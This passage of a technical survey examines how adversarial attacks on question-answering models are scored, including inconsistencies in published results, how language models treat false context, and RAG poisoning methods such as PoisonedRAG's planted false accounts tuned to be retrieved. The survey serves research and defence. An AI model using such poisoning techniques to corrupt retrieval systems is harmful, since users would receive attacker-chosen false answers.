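Suppose also that the attacker picked a wrong answer in advance for each question. The model never gave that answer before the attack but gives it for 12 questions afterwards, nine of which it originally got right.

| Measure | Definition | In this case |
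|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | Right answers after the attack / all questions | 55 / 100 = 55% |
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy before − accuracy after | 80% − 55% = 25 points |
| Relative drop | Accuracy drop / accuracy before | 25 / 80 = 31.25% |
| Any-change rate | Changed answers / all questions | 45 / 100 = 45% |
| Success rate among originally correct answers | Right answers that turn wrong / right answers before | 30 / 80 = 37.5% |
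| Targeted success rate | Answers that match the attacker's choice / all questions | 12 / 100 = 12% |

The success rate among originally correct answers best approximates how often an edit causes the model to make a mistake, because it counts only the 30 answers that were correct before the edit and wrong after it.

Many papers report only accuracy before and after the attack, which is not enough to calculate the success rate. If accuracy on 100 questions falls from 80% to 55%, the attack spoiled at least 25 correct answers, but it may have spoiled 45 and corrected all 20 wrong ones. The success rate among originally correct answers could therefore be from 31% to 56%. For TASA's attack on BERT on SQuAD 1.1, the same calculation gives a range of 50% to 74% by exact match, assuming BERT originally did as well on the attacked questions as on the rest.

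Some researchers avoid this problem by attacking only questions that the model gets right. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for a decision model called Jev, follows the attack toolkit TextAttack in doing so. In the invented case, the 20 wrong answers would then stay wrong, and accuracy after the attack would be 50%, not 55%. The success rate follows directly from the two accuracies under this rule, because

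accuracy after = accuracy before × (1 − success rate) = 80% × 0.625 = 50%

The same drop in accuracy can be a larger share of one model's correct answers than of another's. If the attack doesn't turn any wrong answers into correct ones, a fall from 90% to 65% means that it spoiled about 28% of the correct answers, while a fall from 50% to 25% means that it spoiled half of them.

Papers also use different denominators for targeted rates. Wallace and colleagues divided by all questions of a given type, but *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for similar decision models, divides by the questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. With the second denominator, the targeted rate in the invented case would be 9/80, or 11.25%.

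*InceptionRAG* (2026), which attacks systems that retrieve documents, also reports a "bypass rate" for attacks on defended systems. It tests the defences only on cases where the attack succeeded without them. If an attack succeeds on 60% of questions without a defence and has a bypass rate of 50%, it beats the defence on only 30% of all questions.

### Several tries at one question

The phrase "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but it often means the share of questions on which at least one attack succeeds. *DecisionRobust* reports both:

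rate per question = questions with at least one successful edit / all eligible questions

rate per edit = successful edits / all edits tested on those questions

Suppose an attacker tests five edited passages for each of ten questions. One edit succeeds for each of four questions, and none succeeds for the other six. The success rate is 40% per question and 8% per edit (4 of 50). AddSent's score resembles the per-question rate because it uses the model's worst answer across up to five added sentences, while AddOneSent adds one sentence picked at random.

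Repetition alone can raise a rate per question if the model's answers vary from run to run. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes this point about jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful responses. If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

An attack with 50 tries could therefore appear far stronger than a better one with a single try.

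*JevAdvBench* guards against random errors by asking each original question and each edited version three times. A question is eligible if at least two of the original answers are right, and the attack succeeds if at least two of the answers to the edited version are wrong. Jev gave four wrong answers in 2,388 runs on unedited questions, an error rate of 0.17%, so random errors can explain very little of the measured success.

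A success rate can also account for whether the edit changes the correct answer. *DecisionRobust* counts a success only if the edit passes a label check, but keeps the denominator the same. If six of the 30 spoiled answers in the invented case came from edits that changed the correct answer, the rate would fall from 30/80 to 24/80, or 30%.

### Questions the attack could not edit

Attacks often fail to produce an acceptable passage for some questions. Jia and Liang still count these questions in AddSent's score, using the model's answer to the original passage. TASA's scores exclude them.

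For BERT on SQuAD 1.1, Cao and colleagues list 10,570 original questions but only 9,559 edited examples. The breakdown by type of edit, given earlier, confirms that the score covers only the edited ones. Weighting each group's exact match by its share of the examples gives

0.502 × 22.75 + 0.089 × 51.06 + 0.409 × 58.86 = 40.04

This matches the reported 40.06% apart from rounding, and the three shares add up to 100%, so they cannot include the other 1,011 questions. The published code also tests the victim model on a file of edited examples.

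If BERT answered the missing questions as well as it answered the average question before the attack, its exact match on the full set would be

(9,559 × 40.06 + 1,011 × 80.91) / 10,570 = 43.97

The table shows the same adjustment for three attacks on two datasets. Coverage is the share of questions for which the attack produced a passage. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Attack | Coverage | Reported exact match | Adjusted exact match |
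|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | TextFooler | 74.9 | 67.18 | 70.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | T3 | 91.0 | 71.63 | 72.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | TASA | 90.4 | 40.06 | 44.0 |
| NewsQA | TextFooler | 88.5 | 43.31 | 44.3 |
| NewsQA | T3 | 91.8 | 39.54 | 40.5 |
| NewsQA | TASA | 67.9 | 39.62 | 43.5 |

TASA is still far ahead on SQuAD 1.1. On NewsQA, where it had looked level with T3, it falls three points behind because it produced no passage for nearly a third of the questions. The adjusted figures are estimates, since the missing questions may have been easier or harder than average. For TASA on SQuAD 1.1, the true figure is between 36.2%, if BERT got all the missing questions wrong, and 45.8%, if it got them all right.

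Coverage also affects the comparison between TASA's two edits. After the same adjustment, adding only the false copy does more damage across the whole dataset than only rewording the answer sentence, with BERT scoring 63.4% and 66.6% respectively. The unadjusted scores rank the edits the other way, at 59.63% for the false copy and 54.13% for rewording, but they don't account for rewording producing fewer passages (5,646, compared with 8,709 for the false copy).

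Recalculating all of TASA's scores from the original data may no longer be possible. The code page has some of the edited passages, but its owner has lost access to the university servers that hold the rest.

Li and colleagues do not report QA-Attack's coverage. Their printed algorithm returns nothing if no edit moves the model away from the reference answer. If the scores covered only the returned passages, exact match against that answer should be close to zero, but the reported figure for T5 on SQuAD 1.1 is 5.68%. The average may include failed attacks, or the algorithm may have compared answers with the model's original answer instead of the reference. Alternative reference answers and differences in punctuation could also explain some of the remaining matches.

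### The same attacks in two papers

Cao et al. and Li et al. both tested TextFooler, T3 and TASA on BERT-base with SQuAD 1.1. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Attack | F1, TASA paper | F1, QA-Attack paper | Exact match, TASA paper | Exact match, QA-Attack paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.23 | 88.5 | 80.91 | Not given |
| TextFooler | 78.18 | 23.04 | 67.18 | 37.28 |
| T3 | 78.86 | 8.79 | 71.63 | 16.11 |
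| TASA | 50.87 | 15.27 | 40.06 | 34.33 |

The two BERT models were almost equally accurate before the attacks, but their F1 scores under T3 differ by 70 points. The strongest of the three attacks also differs between the papers, with TASA strongest in its own paper and T3 in the other.

Different versions of the attacks may explain part of the gap. Both teams had to adapt TextFooler, and only Cao and colleagues mention protecting the gold answer from edits. This explanation is weaker for T3, because both teams used its official code without access to the model's gradients. They may still have used different versions of T3, since Cao and colleagues chose the targeted one and Li and colleagues do not specify theirs. The two teams may also have trained BERT differently, and models with the same accuracy on ordinary passages can differ in how well they withstand attacks.

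The choice of questions could matter even more. An exact match has an F1 of 1, so the TASA paper's two scores reveal the average F1 of the answers that were not exact matches. For T3, it is

(78.86 − 71.63) / (100 − 71.63) = 25.5%

The same calculation gives 33.5% for TextFooler and 18.0% for TASA, which are much closer to the F1 scores in the QA-Attack paper. However, Li and colleagues do not describe scoring F1 only on failed answers, and doing so would not explain their low exact-match scores for TextFooler and T3.

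For TASA, the exact-match scores differ by six points, but the F1 scores differ by 36. The stated settings are not enough to determine which of these causes was responsible. Finding out would require the edited passages and the models' answers from both experiments. Until then, ranking a new attack by comparing its score with a figure from either paper would be unreliable.

### Inconsistencies in QA-Attack's results

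F1 cannot be lower than exact match under the standard definitions, but it is lower in 75 of the 96 pairs of scores that Li and colleagues report for the four main datasets of open questions. The 96 pairs cover eight attacks and three models, and the 75 include the two pairs for T5 quoted earlier.

On BoolQ, F1 and exact match should be equal because every answer is a single word. They differ in all 21 pairs of scores. For example, BERT has an F1 of 18.39% and an exact match of 6.51% under QA-Attack. Li and colleagues define F1 as a measure of how well answers match the reference answers, but the difference could be explained if they reported the F1 used in classification, which combines precision and recall for a class such as "yes".

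Two other rows of the BoolQ results look like copying errors. For both TextFooler and T3, all five scores reported for BERT match those for LongT5 to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different models.

F1 and exact match are equal in all 32 rows of results on medical records and financial reports. This is expected for the 16 rows that cover yes/no questions. In the other 16, it would mean that every answer either matched a gold answer exactly or shared no words with it. That is possible when answers are single numbers, as many are in financial reports, but much less likely for medical records.

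The comparison of ways to choose substitute words also mislabels a score. The column heading is exact match, but all six values for BERT's substitutes are F1 scores from the main results. The table shows them beside the exact-match scores from the main results and the values for WordNet, all in per cent.

| Victim and dataset | BERT substitutes, as printed | BERT substitutes, exact match in main results | WordNet substitutes |
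|---|---|---|---|
| T5, SQuAD 1.1 | 4.67 | 5.68 | 5.31 |
| T5, NarrativeQA | 5.61 | 7.23 | 3.99 |
| T5, BoolQ | 8.64 | 13.90 | 21.63 |
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 6.42 | 13.31 | 7.23 |
| BERT, NarrativeQA | 3.86 | 9.34 | 5.67 |
| BERT, BoolQ | 18.39 | 6.51 | 19.35 |

In the printed figures, BERT's substitutes do more damage than WordNet's in five of the six cases. If the WordNet values are exact-match scores, WordNet's substitutes do more damage in four of the six. If they are also F1 scores, only the heading is wrong and the original conclusion mostly stands.

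Several smaller comparisons have similar faults:

- With two substitutes per word, the default setting, T5's F1 on BoolQ is 8.64% in the main results but 15.16% in the test of different numbers of substitutes. The second figure is T3's score in the main results.
- In the test of model size, all three scores for an eight-layer BERT match those of the 12-layer BERT-base in the main results.
- A comparison of text quality lists F1 scores under "EM" for TASA, TextFooler and two other rivals, but an exact-match score for QA-Attack. QA-Attack would still have the lowest score of these five if all the values were exact match.

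The F1 and exact-match scores in the main results are the same in the 2024 preprint and the journal article, and Li's thesis repeats them for the attacks it covers. However, the article changes some text-quality scores without explanation. The rival attack labelled "RobustQA" has a ROUGE score of 83.81 against T5 on NewsQA in the thesis, above QA-Attack's 78.85, but 78.72 in the article. The change may correct an error, since in the thesis this rival has the same ROUGE, BLEU, similarity and exact-match scores against T5 as against BERT. No correction of the remaining inconsistencies appears to have been published.

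The size of QA-Attack's effect is uncertain, and so are small differences between it and other attacks, but this doesn't prove that QA-Attack fails to change answers.

### Scores for text quality

Attack papers also report how much an edit changes the passage and how natural the result looks. The table covers the scores in the TASA and QA-Attack papers.

| Score | What it measures | Text it applies to |
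|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, single words | Share of the original words that remain | Passage |
| BLEU, single words | Share of the new text's words that also occur in the original, with a penalty if the new text is shorter | Passage |
| Similarity | Closeness of two texts' BERT vectors | Passage by definition, answer in the main results |
| Modification rate | Share of words inserted, deleted or replaced | Passage |
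| Grammar errors | Errors found by the program LanguageTool | Passage |
| Perplexity | How surprising GPT-2 finds the text | Passage |

Li and colleagues call their BLEU and ROUGE values "drops" but treat higher values as better. A large drop would mean that little of the original text remained, so the values are probably the scores themselves. Read as a score, QA-Attack's ROUGE value of 90.51 on SQuAD 1.1 roughly fits the reported modification rate of 7.24%.

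The scores on longer passages are harder to explain. A ROUGE score of 78.85 on NewsQA implies that about 21% of the words changed, so if the attack replaces five words, the passage would have only about 24. NewsQA passages average 599 tokens in Cao and colleagues' version of the dataset, and replacing five words in a passage of that length would leave a score above 99. BLEU and ROUGE should also be almost equal when an attack swaps single words one for one, but on SQuAD 1.1 they are 84.11 and 90.51.

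Li and colleagues describe the similarity score in two conflicting ways. They define it as the similarity between the original and edited passages, so a high score would be good. In the main results, they apply it to answers, where a low score suggests that the attack moved the answer further from the correct one. QA-Attack scores 5.91 for T5 on SQuAD 1.1. The same number appears in the text-quality comparison, but there an arrow indicates that higher is better, which would make QA-Attack the worst of the eight methods.

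The two papers also report grammar errors differently. Cao and colleagues count errors per 100 tokens and find 2.98 in the SQuAD 1.1 passages edited by TASA and 2.39 in the originals. Li and colleagues report the increase in errors for successful attacks only, and give 0.13 for TASA without specifying a unit.

Perplexity can differ widely between papers even when both use GPT-2 to measure it. TASA's passages on SQuAD 1.1 have a perplexity of 41 in Cao and colleagues' results and 143 in Li and colleagues'. The victim models differed, and Li and colleagues limited GPT-2's vocabulary.

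These scores can also be misleading when an attack produces passages for only some of the questions. On Natural Questions, the passages that TASA edited to attack BERT have an average perplexity of 44.3, compared with 49.7 for the full set of unedited passages. The edits probably did not make the text more fluent. TASA produced passages for only 8,809 of 12,836 questions, and the originals of those passages may already have been easier to read. A fair test would compare each edited passage with its own original.

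### What a report needs to include

Another team can compare its results with a published attack only if the report includes:

- the exact victim model and its accuracy before the attack on the same questions;
- the five counts in the first table of this section, from which readers can calculate every untargeted rate;
- the rule for deciding that an answer is wrong or has changed, including how it treats partial matches;
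- for a targeted attack, how the attacker chose the answers and how often the model gave them before the attack;
- the number of questions for which the attack produced no passage, and whether the scores include them;
- the perturbation budget and the query budget;
- the number of edited passages tested per question, the number of runs for each, and whether the score is the worst result or an average;
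- the share of successful edits that left the gold answer correct, and who or what checked them;
- for each text-quality score, the software, the unit, the text it applies to and the value for the matching unedited text;
- the edited passages and the model's answers before and after the attack, so that others can recalculate the scores.

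## Altered passages and large language models, including retrieved documents

A large language model can often answer a question without a passage because its training text contained the facts. If someone asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, it may well name John Elway even when the passage does not mention him. BiDAF can only return words from the passage, so it cannot give that answer once an edit removes Elway's name. When a language model keeps its old answer after such an edit, it may have rejected the passage as false or failed to use it.

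### Remembered answers and passage answers

The remembered answer, m, is what the model returns when it sees the question alone:

m = F(q, no passage)

The table shows why a tester needs to know m. It uses the Super Bowl question and assumes the model has memorized "John Elway". The attacker either adds a distractor sentence about Jeff Dean or replaces Elway's name with Dan Marino's throughout the passage.

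| Edit | Answer after the edit | Supported answer | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor sentence | John Elway | John Elway | The model read the passage correctly, or answered from memory |
| Distractor sentence | Jeff Dean | John Elway | The edit deceived the model |
| Name replaced | John Elway | Dan Marino | The model rejected a false passage, or ignored it |
| Name replaced | Dan Marino | Dan Marino | The model followed the passage |

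Asking the question without the passage settles some of these cases. If the model answers incorrectly without the passage but correctly with the unedited one, it almost certainly used the passage, so a wrong answer after a valid edit is a reading error. If it answers correctly without the passage, a correct answer despite a distractor sentence is weak evidence of careful reading. This matters especially for SQuAD because its passages come from Wikipedia, which is in most language models' training data.

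Whether a model should follow a false passage depends on the task. A lawyer who asks what a contract states wants the answer in the contract, while someone who asks a search chatbot a factual question wants the true answer. FaithEval, a benchmark of 4,992 questions with passages, rewards models for following the text. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the correct response to a passage with a false premise is the answer the passage gives. If the passage lacks the answer or contradicts itself, the model should say so.

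Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, plant false documents in a database and count an attack as successful when the model gives the false answer they contain. If a document states that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI, FaithEval would mark the answer "Tim Cook" as correct, while *PoisonedRAG* would count it as a security failure.

*ClashEval* (2024) reports both sides of this trade-off. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave the passage's answer when only the remembered answer was right, and when only the passage was right.

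| Model | Followed a wrong passage | Followed a right passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

A model that always copied the passage would score 100% in both columns. Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct passages about equally often, but GPT-4o followed incorrect ones almost twice as often. This suggests that a model can follow fewer incorrect passages without also following fewer correct ones. All five models are now several generations old.

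### How newer models treat a contradicting passage

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested more recent models on 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each question, a program generated one sentence stating a wrong answer of the right type. For a film that Gus Trikonis directed, for example, the sentence named David Nutter as the director.

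The models were given this false sentence in three situations. In the first, it came before the question. In the second, the model first answered without it, then received it with a note that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives, in per cent, how often the model followed the false sentence and its accuracy without any passage.

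| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Sentence before question | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. Changing only the instruction cut the rate at which Claude followed the same sentence on the same questions from about 100% to 7.6%, so an attack success rate for a language model means little unless the report gives the exact prompt.

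The percentages in the last column appear to exclude answers that matched neither the remembered name nor the false one. A breakdown by how well known the subject was implies that Claude followed the sentence on five questions, and five is 7.6% of 66, not of 100. The same calculation suggests that about half of Gemini's answers matched neither name. Some of these may have been refusals or different wrong answers, so the low rates do not show that the models answered correctly.

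Models switched to a false answer more often when the question was about an obscure subject. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the passage's false answer on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. An attack tested on trivia about famous people may therefore look weaker than it would be on a company's internal documents, which the model has never seen.

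One bare sentence is a crude test, because an attacker could write a whole convincing passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used fuller passages to test five small open models and, in a later revision, GPT-5.2. To establish each model's own answers, they asked each question in several wordings and kept only consistent responses. They then gave each model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If the model answered that a boulder caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and an implausible one was a dance party.

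When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose the remembered answer 89.2% of the time with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When told instead to answer from the passage alone, the model was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

GPT-5.2 did much worse here than GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's test, but the tests also differed. Jeripity Venkata's program picked wrong answers at random, and some were impossible, such as a director who died in 1954 for a series that began in 2008. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from datasets in which each question has at least two acceptable answers, so a model that switched disobeyed the instruction but did not necessarily state a falsehood.

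Jeripity Venkata tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026, when both were recent models. Their makers have since released stronger models, but no one appears to have published a comparable test of them.

### Passages that distract

An attacker can also leave the true passage alone and add an irrelevant one beside it, much as AddSent adds a sentence. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how misleading such a passage is for a given question and model. They show the model the irrelevant passage alone and tell it to answer from the text or return a fixed "no response" message. The distracting effect is the probability that it does not abstain:

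DE = 1 − P(no response | question, passage)

They call a passage hard if its score is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. To test whether the score predicts real errors, they gave seven open models questions from Natural Questions with the passage that contains the answer, either alone or with one distracting passage. They tried both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage accuracy with the true passage alone and the drop in percentage points with each kind of distractor.

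| Model | True passage alone | Lost to a weak distractor | Lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lowered each model's score by 6 to 12 points. The largest model lost the least, but it still lost 5.9 points even though its context included the evidence. In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage explicitly describes the answer *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, yet Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer.

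Most of these errors are probably reading failures, because the true passage remains intact. However, Amiraz and colleagues removed distractors that contained or supported the right answer but kept those that contradicted it. Some of their generated passages describe hypothetical situations with a different answer, and a reader could take one of these as contradicting the true passage.

Search software makes the problem worse. The irrelevant passages that it ranked highest were also the most distracting, and the top few were even more distracting after a second ranking step, which should improve the results. Apparently, an irrelevant passage that looks relevant enough to rank highly is also more likely to mislead the model.

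When Amiraz and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on hard distractors, using 800 questions with five passages each, its accuracy on a mixed test set from Natural Questions rose from 40.3% to 49.4%. Most of the gain came from questions whose passages did not contain the answer, where accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. The model had learned to ignore useless text and answer from memory, which helps on this test set but would lower its score on a benchmark such as FaithEval.

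### Getting a false document to the model

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever turns the question and every text in a database into vectors, then gives the language model the k texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's. These texts form the context passage, so an attacker can change it by adding documents to the database, for example by editing Wikipedia or publishing a web page.

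Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for such an attack. The retrieval condition is that the planted text must be among the k texts the retriever selects. The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the planted text. For a single planted document, and a model that would not otherwise give the target answer, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(target answer | retrieved)

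If the retriever finds a document 60% of the time, and the document misleads the model in 90% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 54% of attempts.

Each PoisonedRAG text has two parts. A language model writes the first, a short false account that supports the target answer. The second makes the text resemble the question so that the retriever will select it. The attacker never queries the victim model or sees the database. In the stronger version of the attack, they know the retriever's parameters and can use them to tune the second part.

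The success measure is a targeted rate. For M questions, with database D, planted texts Γ and target answers rᵢ, it is

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[F(qᵢ, top k texts from D ∪ Γ) = rᵢ]

where the term in the sum is 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. Zou and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three datasets, planted five texts per question and set k to 5. The table shows results for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, with an attacker who does not know the retriever. "Found" is the share of planted texts that the retriever selected, and "success" is the rate above, both in per cent. MS MARCO is a set of Bing searches.

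| Planted text | Natural Questions, found | Natural Questions, success | HotpotQA, found | HotpotQA, success | MS MARCO, found | MS MARCO, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the question only | 100 | 3 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 2 |
| False account only | 48 | 69 | 99 | 100 | 36 | 57 |
| Both parts | 96 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 91 |

Copies of the question fully met the first condition but almost never changed the answer. The false account alone was enough on HotpotQA, where it already resembled the question, but on the other datasets the retriever often failed to return it. The attack's success rate can exceed the share of the attacker's texts that are retrieved, because a single text may be enough to change the answer.

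With both parts in place, about 96% of the text that the model received came from the attacker, although only five planted texts were added to the 2.7 million in the Natural Questions database. A careful person who read only those documents would also give the target answer, so most of these attacks are not valid in the sense used for SQuAD. The 97% measures how easily someone can control the evidence the model receives, and it does not show that the model misread that evidence.

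### Budgets counted in documents

The perturbation budget for these attacks is N, the number of planted documents per question. It does not limit the documents' length or content. The ratio of N to k, the number of documents retrieved, matters more than the size of the database because it determines how much genuine evidence can remain in the model's context.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran PoisonedRAG with one and with five planted documents on Llama-3-8B, which again received five texts per question. They also recorded the model's answers without any planted text. The figures are counts out of 100 questions.

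| Dataset | Planted documents | Answers with the target | Of these, without the target before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 46 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 79 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 62 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 90 |

On HotpotQA, 17 of the 100 answers contained the target before any attack, perhaps because some questions require a choice between two named things and an answer may mention both. The final figure of 60% includes some of these answers, so reporting it alone would overstate the attack's effect. When Dahal and Xiong then removed the planted document from the context, the target disappeared from 45 of the 46 new cases, which is good evidence that the document caused them.

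A wrong answer is more likely to be a reading failure when the model is given one planted document and four other texts than when it is given five planted documents. Even in the first case, it may not be a reading failure, because the other four texts may not contain the right answer.

Later attacks were designed to use only a few planted documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one document per question. The attack in *InceptionRAG* plants two documents in a system that retrieves ten. It succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions items with Gemini 2.0 Flash. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a single document that names the correct answer, denies it and argues for a wrong one. Across eight models from four vendors, no single attack was always the strongest, so a ranking of attacks on one model may not hold for another.

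*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found large differences between models, although its attacks sought malicious output more than wrong answers. They succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 (46.7%), 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60%) and 14 with Llama 4 (93.3%). With only 15 scenarios, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 25% to 70% for GPT-5.3 and from about 70% to 99% for Llama 4.

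An attacker could also plant a document that is harmless alone and misleads only when the model combines it with a true one. Dahal and Xiong tried this on 311 HotpotQA questions. Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's target answer to 27 of them, but only 7 of those answers needed both documents. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave no target answers that needed both. Such attacks would be harder to spot by checking documents one at a time, but they seem difficult to carry out.

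### Small edits to existing documents

GARAG, an attack that Cho and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to the word-replacement attacks on SQuAD. It makes small edits, such as typos, to documents already in the database to imitate the errors found in real text, rather than planting a false account. A typo rarely changes the facts, though one in a date or a name could, so the documents usually still support the gold answer.

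*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) gives a formula that fits edits to an existing document. The attacker picks one document d from the database D and replaces it with an edited version d':

D' = (D without d) ∪ {d'}

PoisonedRAG only adds documents to the database, so the true ones are still there and can compete with the planted ones. An attack that alters a document replaces the original. If the original held the answer, the edit can mislead the model that reads the document, or it can make the retriever rank the document too low for the model to see it. In the second case the model may answer wrongly without having misread anything, so a report should record which documents reached the model.

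An edited document can also be dropped after retrieval, because many real systems use a second program to re-rank the retriever's results and pass only the top few to the model. If the document is retrieved 80% of the time, kept after re-ranking in 50% of those cases, and changes the answer in 60% of the cases where it is kept, the attack succeeds on 24% of attempts. A test that gives the document directly to the model would show a 60% success rate.

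Systems also split long documents into chunks before indexing them. According to *Confundo* (2026), researchers often tested earlier attacks on texts so short that they were never split, and the attacks worked only under those conditions. A split could, for instance, separate the words that get the text retrieved from the false claim.

### Scoring answers in free text

Exact match is too strict for a language model, which may answer "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" when the target answer is "Sam Altman". Zou and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if the target answer occurs anywhere in the output. They checked this rule against their own reading of the answers and found similar success rates for most models. With GPT-4, string matching gave 97% and the human check 92%. The largest gap was eight percentage points, for the small open model Vicuna-7B.

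String matching misses correct answers that are paraphrased or shortened. For example, Jeripity Venkata's program ignored words of fewer than six letters, so it could miss an answer of just "Nolan". String matching also does not distinguish a claim from a denial. The answer "One document names Tim Cook, but this appears to be false" contains the target, so it counts as a success for the attacker.

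Denials become common when a defence asks the model to weigh conflicting sources. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, a defence that does this, on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted document each. By string matching, it removed the target from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others, so it appeared to have no net benefit. When the researchers read all 40 pairs, they found that 16 of the removals were genuine but only six of the introductions were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting it.

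The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the answers. Dahal and Xiong used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer endorsed the target, and it could also mark an answer as uncertain. In a blind check of 95 answers, it gave a firm verdict on 69, and 64 of those verdicts matched human judgments. It marked the other 26, more than a quarter, as uncertain. Counting uncertain cases as failed attacks may make the system look safer than it is.

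Language models used as judges also retain answers from their training. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between people. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper for toothache, and the model under test accurately repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was to report what the passage said. Altered passages are often deliberately false, so this bias affects them more than ordinary text.

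Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems. Sun and colleagues used them for most of their tests. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited exam questions instead of passages and let the model output only a single letter. But the options show the model the answer the attacker wants, which an ordinary user's question would not do.

### Why unattacked runs need repeating

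A text generator that picks words partly at random can give different answers to the same question and passage. Suppose that a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Two runs agree if both produce the first answer or both produce the second, so they disagree with probability

1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 18%

An edit with no effect would therefore seem to change the answer 18% of the time, and if five such edits were tried, at least one would seem to change it 47% of the time.

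Running the unedited passage twice shows how often the answer changes by chance. This is the background rate for a single edit, but subtracting it does not give the size of the edit's effect. Suppose a model gives one of two answers, and an edit lowers the probability of the first from 0.9 to 0.6. Two unedited runs disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, while an unedited run and an edited run disagree 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. The difference is 24 points, although the probability fell by 30. It is better to run each version many times and compare how often the right answer appears.

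Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, build this into their definition. They reword the question and keep the passage fixed, but the same approach would work for edited passages. Their attacker seeks the wording q' that gives the highest average score for unfaithful answers:

E[H(q', C, y)], averaged over the model's random outputs y

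H measures how poorly the passage supports an answer. One unlucky output has little influence if the tester estimates this average from enough runs.

Another option is to sample several answers and keep the most common one, as Obadinma and Zhu (2025) do in one test in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. They also report answer changes separately for questions the model originally got right and those it got wrong, so corrections do not count as damage.

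Many studies instead lower the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Zou and colleagues set it to 0.1, and Jeripity Venkata set it to 0. Repeated runs then agree more often, but they test only the model's most likely answers, and chatbot users may get others.

### Defences for retrieval systems

Xiang and colleagues proved the certificates described earlier for RobustRAG. This system has the model answer separately from each group of passages, so a planted document affects only the response from its own group. TrustRAG instead filters out suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and what it learned in training.

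Dahal and Xiong adapted both defences to Llama-3-8B, using the keyword version of RobustRAG. The original systems might do better or worse than these adaptations. They also tried simply instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The table shows how many of 100 answers counted as successful attacks on Natural Questions, with one planted document per question.

| Defence | By string matching | By the judging model |
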